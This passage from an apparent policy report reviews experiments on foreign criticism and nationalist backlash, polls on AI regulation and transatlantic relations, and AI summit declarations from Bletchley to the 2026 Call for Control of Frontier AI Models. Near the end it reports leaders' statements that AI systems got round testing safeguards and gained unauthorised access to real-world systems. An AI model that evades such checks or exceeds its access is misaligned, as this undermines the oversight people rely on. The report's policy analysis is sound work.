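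*Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* (Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin, 2022) is the best-known climate study of this kind, but it is more ambiguous than its title suggests. Williamson describes its two experiments in *How citizens' nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*. Each involved about 2,000 Brazilians in January 2020. In the first, participants read that either an ally or an adversary had criticised Brazil for mismanaging fires and deforestation in the Amazon, then said how far they agreed with one possible response, such as keeping silent, expressing regret or rejecting the criticism. In the second, the criticism came from unnamed countries, and some participants also read that these countries had called the rainforest a common good belonging to all humanity.

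The more attached people felt to Brazil, the more they wanted their government to reject the criticism, although most of the strongly attached still opposed leaving international agreements. Neither the critic's identity nor the wording made a difference to their answers.

But everyone in both experiments read some criticism, so the researchers could compare critics and wordings but could not compare criticism with no criticism. Strongly attached Brazilians may already have held defiant views. Spektor and colleagues later wrote that shaming "might not spark nationalist backlash" and called for more research on when it does.

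### Why a friend's criticism might count for more

In Terman's theory, criticising a friend is risky because the friend may retaliate or cool towards the critic. Governments therefore tend to do it only when they care strongly about the rule at stake, so the target has good reason to think they are sincere. The target also risks damaging a friendship it values if it ignores them. A rival risks little by criticising. Its criticism looks like an attempt to do damage, and the target can safely ignore it. As Terman writes in Public Seminar, criticism is therefore most common where it is least likely to work.

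Terman's evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, a UN process in which governments take turns having other members comment on their human rights records. The government under review must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. Terman found that governments criticize their friends less harshly and avoid the most sensitive subjects with them. They also accept a recommendation more often from a friend than from another government when the substance is the same.

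There is some evidence that the review itself changes behaviour, beyond the promises governments make when they accept recommendations. The UN drew lots to decide when each country would be reviewed, so the effect of a review can be estimated independently of who chose to criticise whom. Reviews appear to have led governments to put more officials on trial for abuses and grant more amnesties to political opponents, but also to create fewer truth commissions. There was no sign of a general backlash. However, the review routinely covers every country, which makes it very different from a public attack on one of them.

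In most of Terman's cases where foreign criticism failed, people saw the critics as domineering. Western governments threatened to cut aid to Uganda over a bill against homosexuality, and the bill became a symbol of national independence. According to Terman, President Yoweri Museveni preferred something milder, but he signed the bill anyway. In Nigeria, a court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery in 2002. Nigerian women's groups publicly asked Western campaigners to stop sending petitions and letters, because opponents were accusing the groups of colluding with foreign governments.

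Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, attributes such reactions to emotion. People can easily take an outsider's condemnation of local practices as contempt and respond with anger and resistance.

Neither the American nor the Brazilian experiment found any difference between criticism from allies and criticism from other countries, which is odd if friends' criticism is more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that it is more persuasive to governments but not to voters. Officials know what their country gets from an ally and what it could lose, while a survey participant who reads the word "ally" has no particular relationship in mind and nothing at risk. Human rights may also differ from climate policy in this respect, as Tingley and Tomz suggest. In either case, experiments provide little support for the idea that voters will listen to a country simply because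 it is an ally.

Terman's claim that friends seldom criticise each other depends on such criticism hurting the government that makes it. Kiratli (2025), in *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion*, found that it can be popular at home. In December 2024, 1,502 Americans judged how their government should treat allies that had acted against American interests, for example by buying Russian weapons or spending too little on defence. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated publicly denouncing the ally 1.24 points higher than carrying on as before, and cutting military support 1.62 points higher. They were somewhat gentler with democracies, but support for economic penalties differed by only about a third of a point.

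Other governments know that such attacks are popular, so they have less reason to read one as a costly sign of real concern.

### Who hears the criticism

The earlier experiments on shaming gave people the criticism whether they wanted it or not, and many would never have read it outside a survey. If willing and unwilling readers reacted alike, this would simply make the measured effects too large, but Gruffydd-Jones found that they react differently.

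In a June 2021 study, 1,163 Chinese internet users chose which of three articles they would like to read. One headline was about the United States condemning China's response to COVID-19. The others were about foreign students receiving a vaccine and monster films losing their appeal. About a third of the participants (397) picked the American criticism. Of these, 62 percent had above-average scores for nationalism, compared with 74 percent of the other participants. Nationalists were therefore less likely to choose the criticism, although the researcher had predicted that they would seek it out.

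He then randomly gave each person either the full article on the criticism or the one on monster films, regardless of which they had chosen. In the article on the criticism, the American secretary of state accused China of concealing the epidemic and blamed it for the global spread of the virus.

Backlash appeared only among the 766 people who had preferred to read something else. The criticism raised their satisfaction with the central government by 3 points on a 100-point scale and with local government by 4.8. It also made them more inclined to call China democratic and the best country in the world. Among those who had asked for the criticism, almost every effect was below one point, and none was statistically significant.

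Even the unwilling readers did not change their view of how well the government had handled the pandemic. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that more than a year of personal experience had already settled their opinion. They also became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into China's early response, so people can rally to their government and still want it investigated. They may have become more worried about the virus, or they may have wanted an inquiry to clear their country's name.

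Whether a backlash happens can therefore depend on how widely the criticism is publicized. If everyone in a population like this one read the article, average satisfaction with the central government would rise by about 2 points, because it would rise by about 3 points among two thirds of people and hardly at all among the third who are willing to read it. If only that third read it, the average would barely move.

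A leader who wants a backlash against foreign criticism has reason to spread that criticism as widely as possible. Gruffydd-Jones thinks this is why nationalist media in China repeat American attacks that their readers would rather avoid. Foreign critics who fear a backlash therefore have a reason to keep their remarks away from such media. The same reasoning applies to allied governments. A technical objection to a draft AI rule will reach officials, lobbyists and a few journalists, and is unlikely to rouse anyone else, whereas a speech by an American vice president that leads the evening news will reach people who did not seek it out. European politicians who want to defend the AI Act can quote that speech at every opportunity, but those who want to weaken the law quietly have good reason not to mention it.

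This is a single experiment, conducted in an authoritarian country and using an aggressive accusation from its main rival. Everyone also saw the critical headline when choosing an article, so the experiment measured the effect of reading the full story rather than of learning that the criticism existed. The measured backlash is therefore probably smaller than the actual one. It is unclear whether citizens of democracies sort themselves in the same way when an ally criticises them, particularly because opposition parties and independent media there can take the critic's side.

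### American pressure on NATO allies

NATO's long quarrel over defence spending is useful evidence because it involves real allies and budgets. American complaints go back to the alliance's early years. According to War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, President Kennedy accused the allies of living off "the fat of the land". In the 1980s, Senator Sam Nunn narrowly lost a vote to withdraw a third of American troops from Europe for each year in which the allies missed a spending guideline.

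The allies later adopted a target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. In 2016, the United States spent 3.6 percent, and the only other allies to meet the target were Greece, Britain, Estonia and Poland, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Even this simple measure was misleading, since Greece cut its defence budget but stayed above 2 percent because its economy had collapsed.

Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Transatlantic Shakedown*, compared presidents' public statements about allied spending with what the allies then spent in the four categories that NATO tracks. They also considered other possible influences, including foreign threats, government budgets, economic growth and unemployment. They concluded that negative language was "at best ineffective" and might reduce the allies' contributions in the long run.

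This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because presidents presumably complain most about allies that spend little and intend to continue. That would make criticism look less effective than it is. The finding still counts against the theory of Terman, one of the four co-authors, which predicts that allies make the most effective critics. Both could be true if criticism loses its force when an ally repeats it for decades and nothing happens to those who ignore it.

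Threatening to abandon an ally is different from criticising it. In late October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, researchers surveyed 2,973 people in Britain, Sweden and Germany. They told one group that polls suggested Donald Trump would win, and quoted his remark that he would encourage Russia to do "whatever the hell they want" to allies that failed to pay. A second group read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and that her commitment to NATO was "ironclad". A third group read only a description of NATO and its spending target.

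People who read the threat were 2.9 points more willing to raise defence spending, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the reassurance. They were also 2.1 points less supportive of continued cooperation in NATO, although this difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for characteristics such as age and politics. Compared with people who had read nothing about the election, they were 3.9 points more in favour of their country making defence decisions without consulting others. Support for closer defence cooperation in the EU did not change reliably.

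On average, the threat raised support for spending and lowered support for NATO, but these effects came from different countries. In Germany it raised support for spending by 5.7 points and had no clear effect on support for NATO. In Britain it lowered support for NATO by 4.5 points, while the threat and the reassurance raised support for spending by about the same amount. In Sweden the threat had no reliable effect on either. NATO remained popular in all three countries, and the changes in support were small.

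An earlier experiment by Blankenship is less useful than it could be because scholars summarise it differently. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* cites it as finding that threats and shaming did not significantly change public support for burden-sharing in countries such as Germany and Poland, as long as people still trusted American protection. Other researchers cite it as finding a slight rise in support, accompanied by anger and distrust towards the United States.

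At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the NATO allies pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, which seems to contradict the pessimistic view of pressure. Trump had asked for 5 percent, more than the 3.4 percent that the United States itself spent in 2024, as the Washington Examiner's *NATO's troubling new addiction to defense spending gimmicks* (2025) noted. Kiratli, in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, puts the cost at $1.9 trillion a year across the alliance and says that European leaders agreed largely to satisfy American demands.

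The figure is good evidence for that claim. Governments responding only to Russia would have had no obvious reason to choose the number Trump had named. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was probably necessary too, since decades of American complaints had achieved much less when Europe was safer. The pledge doesn't refute Becker and colleagues, who studied criticism in earlier years, when few allies believed the United States would leave. It suggests that a credible threat can get a government to make a promise when that government already has a strong reason of its own to comply. It won't be clear until the 2030s whether the threat can also get governments to spend the money, and the record of the 2 percent target is not encouraging. Spain's prime minister had already called the new goal "unreasonable".

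### How far the findings carry over to AI

None of these experiments covered AI policy. The Paris result, the strongest evidence that criticism can persuade, depended on a measurable promise. Participants knew that their government had promised 25 percent and delivered 5, so foreigners could accuse it of breaking its word. Allied governments have made no comparable promise about AI. The Bletchley Declaration lists risks without setting a level of protection, so almost any policy is consistent with it. Critics can only argue that another country's policy is unwise, which voters can more easily dismiss as a foreign opinion. If allies jointly promised something measurable, such as testing every frontier model before release, criticism of a government that fell short would probably carry more weight.

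The critics in the climate and human rights experiments also wanted more protection for the climate or for people, whereas American officials who attack the AI Act want lighter rules for an industry whose leading companies are American. Europeans may discount this criticism as self-interested, as people do with a rival's criticism in Terman's theory, even though the United States is an ally. A European backlash against American criticism would therefore strengthen support for AI rules in Europe, while an American backlash against European complaints about lax regulation would weaken support for them in the United States.

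Average responses may hide differences between political groups. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans to foreign criticism that agreed with their own party's view of climate policy. European voters who already think the EU regulates too much could similarly welcome American criticism of the AI Act, while the law's supporters became more determined to keep it. A survey could then find no change in overall support for the law even though the argument over it had become more bitter and a compromise harder to reach.

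People's opinions about AI rules are probably less settled than their opinions about a pandemic they have lived through, so foreign criticism should more easily change what they think of the policy itself, not just how loyal they feel to their government. But the change could go in either direction, and it might not last once both governments have responded.

The NATO experiment comes closest to the recent disputes because it used a real threat from a real ally, but its main result may not apply to AI. When the United States threatens to leave Europe undefended, higher defence spending is both what Washington demands and what Europeans need to protect themselves. On AI, Washington asks for looser rules, but a European who fears losing access to American technology has reason to want European chips, data centres and models. A threat over AI is therefore more likely to increase support for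 digital sovereignty than for deregulation.

An experiment on foreign criticism of AI rules would have to vary who the critic is, whether the critic wants stricter or looser rules, and whether the criticism comes with a threat. Researchers should ask participants separately about the rule, the government and a joint agreement with the critic's country, since a person might want to keep the rule but refuse the agreement. They should also ask participants beforehand whether they would choose to read the criticism. The experiment would need to be large to detect small effects. About 80 people per group are enough to detect a change like the 22-point fall in the Paris experiment, but detecting a three-point change in a yes-or-no answer, which is closer to the size of the NATO effects, would take about 4,400 per group.

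## Surveys of public opinion on AI rules and foreign pressure

A government that constrains AI over an ally's objections risks tariffs, lost access to technology, or at least worse relations with a partner it needs. Existing polls don't clearly show whether voters would accept these consequences. Polls that mentioned an ally mostly asked about social media and Big Tech, while polls about AI mostly didn't mention an ally. Both kinds found large majorities for regulation, so they give some idea of how far allied governments could regulate AI without losing public support.

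### Choosing between AI rules in seven countries

Most people agree that AI needs regulation when a pollster asks them, but they don't have to weigh any trade-offs to say so. In a conjoint experiment, each participant chooses between two invented policies whose features a computer has picked at random. Researchers then compare how often people choose policies with and without a certain feature. Because the features are random, the difference measures how much that feature itself affects people's choices.

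Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
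- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would be national or "agreed internationally by many countries".

Aiming a proposal at safety rather than innovation raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while making it international rather than national raised it by 2.9. These averages understate how strongly respondents favored one option over the other, because the two proposals matched on any given feature in about 43 percent of pairs. When the proposals differed on the feature in question, respondents chose safety over innovation an estimated 61 percent of the time and international over national rules only about 53 percent of the time.

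The table shows the effect of each feature, in percentage points, by country.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | 0 |
| South Africa | +14 | −3 | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| China | +1 | +10 | −4 |

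The safety effects in India and China are small enough to be due to chance. In the three allied countries they are large, and the preference for international rules is weak or absent.

If the effects add up, which is roughly what Lundgren and Tallberg found, respondents would choose a national safety rule written by the government in about 62 percent of its comparisons in Britain, 61 percent in Germany and 60 percent in the United States. They would choose an international rule aimed at innovation, also written by governments, in 43 or 44 percent. A British or German government could therefore probably reject a loose joint agreement and keep a strict national rule without upsetting most voters. But few voters would mind much if the government never reached a joint agreement at all. In Putnam's terms, public opinion rules out the loosest deals but does little to increase the overlap between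 the allies' win-sets.

International rules were more popular for warfare, where they gained 5 points, than for policing or the workplace, where they gained about 2. Frontier AI may be closer to warfare, since an engineered epidemic or a loss of control would cross borders, but the experiment did not cover it. The proposals also did not name the countries that would take part, and people find "many countries" a more attractive partner than one government that has just threatened their own.

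The preference for international rules came from people who thought their country should cooperate on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. People who disagreed had almost no such preference. A dispute that made voters more protective of sovereignty could therefore eliminate the small overall preference, though nobody has tested this.

The participants came from online panels, and 39 percent failed a demanding check of whether they were reading the questions. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers probably made the effects look smaller than they are.

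Simpler polls that mention a drawback of regulation have produced similar results. In a YouGov research paper, English, Posthofen and colleagues report that 78 percent of people in Britain wanted effective regulation even if it slowed AI down, while 8 percent wanted developers to be free to do as they choose. The figures were 76 and 10 percent in Australia, 71 and 14 percent in the United States, and 59 and 19 percent in Germany. In a 2026 Eurobarometer survey, the European Commission found that 80 percent of Europeans wanted AI development to be carefully regulated for safety, even if this constrained developers.

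### European digital laws and relations with Washington

In January 2026, YouGov asked a more pointed question of just over 1,000 adults in each of five EU countries. They had to choose between two statements. In one, it was more important for the EU to protect Europeans' online safety and digital privacy, "even if this damages the relationship with the USA". In the other, good relations with the United States were more important, even if the EU had to relax its laws on these subjects. The answers, from YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), were as follows:

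| Country | Online safety and privacy first | Relations with the US first | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Germany | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Spain | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Italy | 61% | 18% | 22% |
| Poland | 60% | 23% | 17% |

The majority in France included most voters on the nationalist right. YouGov found that people who had voted for Marine Le Pen in 2022 put the laws first by 64 to 21 percent, compared with 81 to 7 percent among Emmanuel Macron's voters.

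People vs Big Tech, a campaign group that wants tougher enforcement, paid for the poll. Euronews (2026) describes the group as a movement of 149 civil society organisations. The order of the questions probably helped its case. Participants had just read that the EU had fined X, formerly Twitter, for breaking its laws, and had said whether the EU should take further action if X failed to comply. Between 60 and 78 percent said it should. Thinking about a company that broke the law is likely to make people more willing to defend the law.

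The question also did not cover frontier AI. Laws on privacy and online safety protect people from familiar harms, such as the misuse of their data, while the AI Act's duties for frontier developers concern dangers that most people have never encountered. The poll is good evidence that Europeans dislike the idea of relaxing their laws to please Washington. It is a guess that they would accept the same damage to relations for the sake of testing AI models, but general support for AI regulation makes that guess reasonable.

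Earlier polls had put the choice in terms of Donald Trump. In June 2025, YouGov surveyed 6,470 people in France, Germany and Spain for two campaign groups, People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe. People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025) reports that about two thirds wanted Europe to enforce its laws on Big Tech companies even if this damaged relations with Trump, while 13 to 14 percent wanted the opposite. Published figures from this poll need some care because they differ. The campaigners' release gives the share of French people who called enforcement too relaxed as 42 percent, whereas Corlin's *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech* gives it as 63 percent.

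Later in 2025, YouGov asked a similar question in more countries, including allies outside the EU. English and colleagues found majorities for enforcing the rules in Britain (75 to 9 percent), Australia (74 to 11), Canada (66 to 15), Germany (64 to 11), France (53 to 17) and Italy (53 to 15). Support was weakest in Romania, at 43 to 29. The researchers warn that Trump's own unpopularity probably accounts for a significant part of these answers. The January poll should be less open to this problem because it asked about "the USA" rather than its president, but it also replaced "Big Tech" with the safety and privacy of Europeans, which few people would want to vote against.

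None of these questions described specific consequences. Participants had to imagine whether "damaging the relationship" meant something like an angry speech or the loss of a car factory. Issue linkage harms particular people in definite ways, so even 73 percent support may not be enough to protect a law.

Many people also pay little attention to the subject. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports a March 2026 YouGov poll in which 89 percent of French participants had heard little or nothing about their government's plan to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French alternative. Across the same five EU countries, just over 60 percent of people thought replacing American services with European ones was a good idea and 13 percent thought it was a bad one, but only 40 percent thought it was realistic. In Germany, 51 percent thought it was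 unrealistic, although hardly anyone there opposed it.

That scepticism matters because a threat to cut off technology works only on people who believe they cannot do without it. Many Europeans would like digital sovereignty but do not expect it soon, so they may accept a concession they dislike.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

A joint rule also requires people to trust the governments that would run it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on this trust in 25 countries, based on surveys of 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and 3,605 Americans in March. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, 53 percent the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

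Allied publics differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only about four in ten in Italy and Greece did. At least half of South Koreans trusted the United States, but in most European countries fewer than half did. Americans trusted the EU (43 percent) about as much as their own government (44 percent).

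A US-led arrangement would therefore start at a disadvantage in much of Europe, although it might be well received in South Korea. European politicians who wanted to join one would find some support on the populist right. Supporters of right-wing populist parties, including Alternative for Germany (AfD), National Rally in France and Reform UK, trusted the United States on AI more than other voters did. Only 43 percent of AfD supporters trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78 percent of other German voters. Right-wing populist voters are also the most likely to welcome American criticism of European law.

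People's trust in a country to regulate AI may depend as much on their general feelings about the country as on its AI policy. In Turkey, 57 percent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who disliked it. If trust does depend on liking the country, a dispute over tariffs or territory could weaken support for a joint AI body even if people's views on AI stayed the same.

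People who are excited about AI tend to trust regulators more than people who are worried about it. In Greece, 62 percent of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30 percent of those who were mainly concerned. This is a problem for supporters of joint safety rules, because the people with the most reason to want such rules are less likely to trust the institutions that would enforce them.

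### American voters and the race with China

American opponents of strict AI rules argue that regulation would give China the lead in AI. In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found a similar majority for stricter domestic rules, even if these made American companies less competitive.

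In that earlier survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. They may not see a conflict between these aims and safety rules. Someone who doubts that the rules would end America's lead can choose them in a poll without feeling that they have given anything up. Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must abandon oversight to win, doesn't persuade most Americans when a pollster puts it in a single sentence. A long campaign by politicians and companies might persuade more of them, especially if a Chinese model moved visibly ahead.

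In December 2023, when the EU's AI Act was close to adoption, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours tighter control of AI, polled 1,222 American adults about the law. After reading about its risk tiers and testing requirements, 48 percent supported its passage and 13 percent opposed it, according to the institute's *Poll*. In addition, 64 percent said the United States needed similar testing rules for powerful models. The question described the law favourably, and no American president was attacking European digital law at the time. Republicans who have since heard their own leaders condemn such laws might answer differently today.

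American supporters of safety rules thus seem to have a domestic majority without help from abroad. Nothing in these polls suggests that this majority wants to share the rules with allies, and Lundgren and Tallberg's American participants were indifferent between national and international rules.

### Elites and publics

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), which summarises a conference, concludes that the European and American publics differ little in what they will accept, and that the important gap "divides elites from the rest of society". It rejects the view that the transatlantic dispute arises because Europeans are cautious and Americans adventurous.

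For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. On average, people in every country accepted most of the uses, and fully autonomous killing was the least popular everywhere. Differences between countries were moderate. The best predictor of a person's support was how beneficial they thought AI was in general.

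Military AI is a narrow basis for a claim about AI governance, but surveys about rules also support the conclusion that the publics differ more in their feelings about cooperation and one another's governments than in how strict they want the rules to be. On Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale of whether AI needs regulation, Germany averaged 5.3, the United States 5.4 and Britain 5.5. In the YouGov polls, Americans were more willing than Germans to slow AI down for the sake of regulation.

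The claim about elites has much weaker support. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey officials or executives, so their data cannot show how far elites differ from the public. Jungherr said at the conference that elites and journalists can overstate public resistance to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap in the other direction, with safety raising a proposal's chances by 8.5 points less among "elite" participants than among others. Both could be true, since people can accept many uses of AI and still want strict rules for them.

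Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as people with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, few of whom make AI policy. These elites favoured government authority over company self-regulation more strongly than other participants did, so they don't seem to favour deregulation. The comparison also pools all seven countries. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese one, but only about 13 percent in Germany, Britain and the United States. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, so some of the apparent gap between elites and other participants may reflect differences between countries.

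Comparing opinion with policy gives better evidence of a gap. The American government has promoted light regulation although most Americans want more regulation, and the EU has delayed part of a law whose aims most Europeans support. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, attributes the European Commission's turn towards lighter rules partly to pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and also points to Europe's own technology lobby. There is therefore good reason to think that American and European voters disagree less with each other than with their own governments. But polls cannot show whether a government departed from public opinion because of lobbying, economic worries or foreign threats.

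### Stated preferences and changed minds

The French figure of 73 percent measures support in January 2026, but not whether the dispute changed it. Support could have risen from 60 percent in a backlash, fallen from 80 percent because the threat worked, or stayed about the same because hardly anyone noticed the dispute. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require at least answers to the same question from before the dispute.

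The earlier YouGov polls do not reliably supply the missing comparison, because their questions differed. French support for enforcement went from about two thirds in June 2025 to 53 percent later that year and 73 percent in January 2026. Over that period, the wording changed from annoying Trump to damaging relations with the United States, and from Big Tech to Europeans' own safety. Such changes can easily move an answer by 20 points, so these figures do not establish that the French public grew weary and then defiant.

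General opinion of the United States worsened over a series of disputes. YouGov's *US European relationship January 2026* (2026) compares answers from that month with an earlier survey. The share of people who saw the United States as friendly to Europe fell from 70 to 41 percent in Germany, from 73 to 39 in Spain, and from 80 to 26 in Denmark, whose territory of Greenland Trump wanted. The falls in France (64 to 53) and Italy (61 to 52) were much smaller. Yet of the five countries in the January poll, France was the most in favor of putting digital laws first, well ahead of Spain, where opinion of the United States had fallen far more. Only four countries have both sets of figures, too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that support for digital laws was strongest where opinion of the United States fell most.

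A survey experiment could avoid this problem only if it varied the foreign pressure itself. Abendroth-Dias, in *Who, why, and when to regulate AI*, studied the EU and the United States through 65 interviews with experts and officials and an experiment on 1,310 people. The experiment tested how descriptions of risk affect support for regulation. Each participant read about one randomly chosen risk of AI: disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online. None read about a foreign government objecting to the rules, so the results can't show how people respond to pressure from an ally.

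Surveys are useful to people who campaign for AI rules. Descriptions of disinformation and dangers to children affected conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than those of liberals, who were already more supportive. Conservatives are also the voters most inclined to trust Washington on AI, so a European government trying to keep majority support for its rules under American pressure might do better to talk about children than about sovereignty.

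## Joint declarations and shared testing, 2023 to 2026

The six most important AI declarations that governments signed from 2023 to 2026 have no legal force.

| Text | United States | Britain | EU | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Governments agreed to study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Governments backed cooperation between AI safety institutes, and companies made separate promises |
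| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | General aims, such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Voluntary initiatives, many of them about spreading AI's benefits |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Leaders asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared incident reports |
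| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Companies promised shutdown controls and some outside testing, and governments promised to share warnings |

The United States, Britain and the EU all signed a text only when it required little or nothing of developers. The United States signed neither of the two texts in late 2026 in which governments asked for testing and shutdown controls. Worsening relations could explain this, but so could the content of each text.

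### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the main allies were all moving towards more oversight. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that week, the G7 group of large democracies announced a code of conduct, and EU negotiators were close to a final text of the AI Act. *Dispatch from Bletchley Park* (Andrijanič and Lawler, 2023) called the summit's declaration unprecedented because its 28 signatories included the United States, the EU and China.

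American and European officials were also working less visibly in the Trade and Technology Council, a transatlantic forum, where they had agreed on 65 definitions of AI terms. They needed shared definitions because both sides promised a "risk-based" approach to AI but meant different things by it.

Andrijanič and Lawler also questioned whether frontier risk was the most pressing problem, and wanted later summits to deal with disinformation and bias too. Many governments agreed, and the later summits covered more subjects, which left less room for the frontier risks that had prompted the Bletchley summit.

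At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the most important promises came from companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates made voluntary safety commitments, according to TVC News. Each company agreed to publish a policy setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This fully qualifies as a constraint, but each company chose its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it.

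Governments and companies intended to use the next summit, in Paris, to define "red lines", levels of risk that would require safeguards internationally.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

The Paris summit produced no red lines. France had named it the AI Action Summit while Biden was still president, and given it a broad agenda that included jobs, culture and AI for public services. The move away from frontier risk therefore began before the Trump administration took office. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

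On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. The Financial Times report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes his warning to Europe against "overly precautionary" rules and his promise that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

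Vance's speech was mostly external criticism, and much of it was not about frontier AI. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that he attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, arguing that governments were using measures meant for children to keep adults from seeing material they considered misinformation. He asked Europeans to approach AI with "optimism rather than trepidation" and warned that partnerships with authoritarian regimes are never worthwhile in the long run. He also hinted at coercion by saying the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, but he named no penalty.

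About 60 states signed the summit's statement that day, but the United States and Britain did not. The American delegation gave no separate explanation, so Vance's speech is the best public evidence of its reasons. In it, he objected to precaution itself and to foreign rules for American companies.

The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. A government spokesman said Britain was not aware of the American reasons. Critics suspected that Prime Minister Keir Starmer, who did not attend, wanted to avoid offending Trump.

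Britain's later behaviour gives some support to its own explanation for the refusal. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which the United States did not sign and which deals directly with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By then, however, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AI systems had caused several serious incidents. The same record is therefore also consistent with Britain having wanted to please Washington in 2025. In either case, Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the refusal, because officials negotiate such statements well before leaders arrive.

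### From the UN to Delhi

American opposition became broader over the following year. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that American officials declined to sign the declaration in Paris but did not explicitly reject global governance. That changed at the UN in September 2025, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert "centralized control" over AI (Axios, 2025). CSIS contrasts this with American positions under Biden and in Trump's first term. In 2019, Trump's administration had supported the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

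Kratsios led the American delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". On the last scheduled day, before the leaders published their declaration, he repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

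The United States then signed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration contained only voluntary initiatives and created no body with any authority, so American officials could sign it without changing their position.

The Delhi declaration suggests that bad relations alone do not prevent joint declarations. Governments signed it only a month after Trump had threatened several European allies with tariffs over Greenland, in one of the worst transatlantic quarrels in decades. The evidence is weak, though, because signing required almost nothing of the governments.

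The American delegation also promoted AI exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a plan to supply allies with "sovereign AI technologies" and presents the rejection of global governance as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty". For many Europeans, by contrast, digital sovereignty means buying less from American companies.

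The United States is still open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that a State Department official drew this distinction in June. American policy favours working with like-minded countries and opposes giving authority to global bodies that China and Russia could influence, which leaves room, at least in principle, for agreements among allies.

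### The call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a call for tighter control of frontier AI. The leaders who signed it said that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The text, which is available as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

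- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
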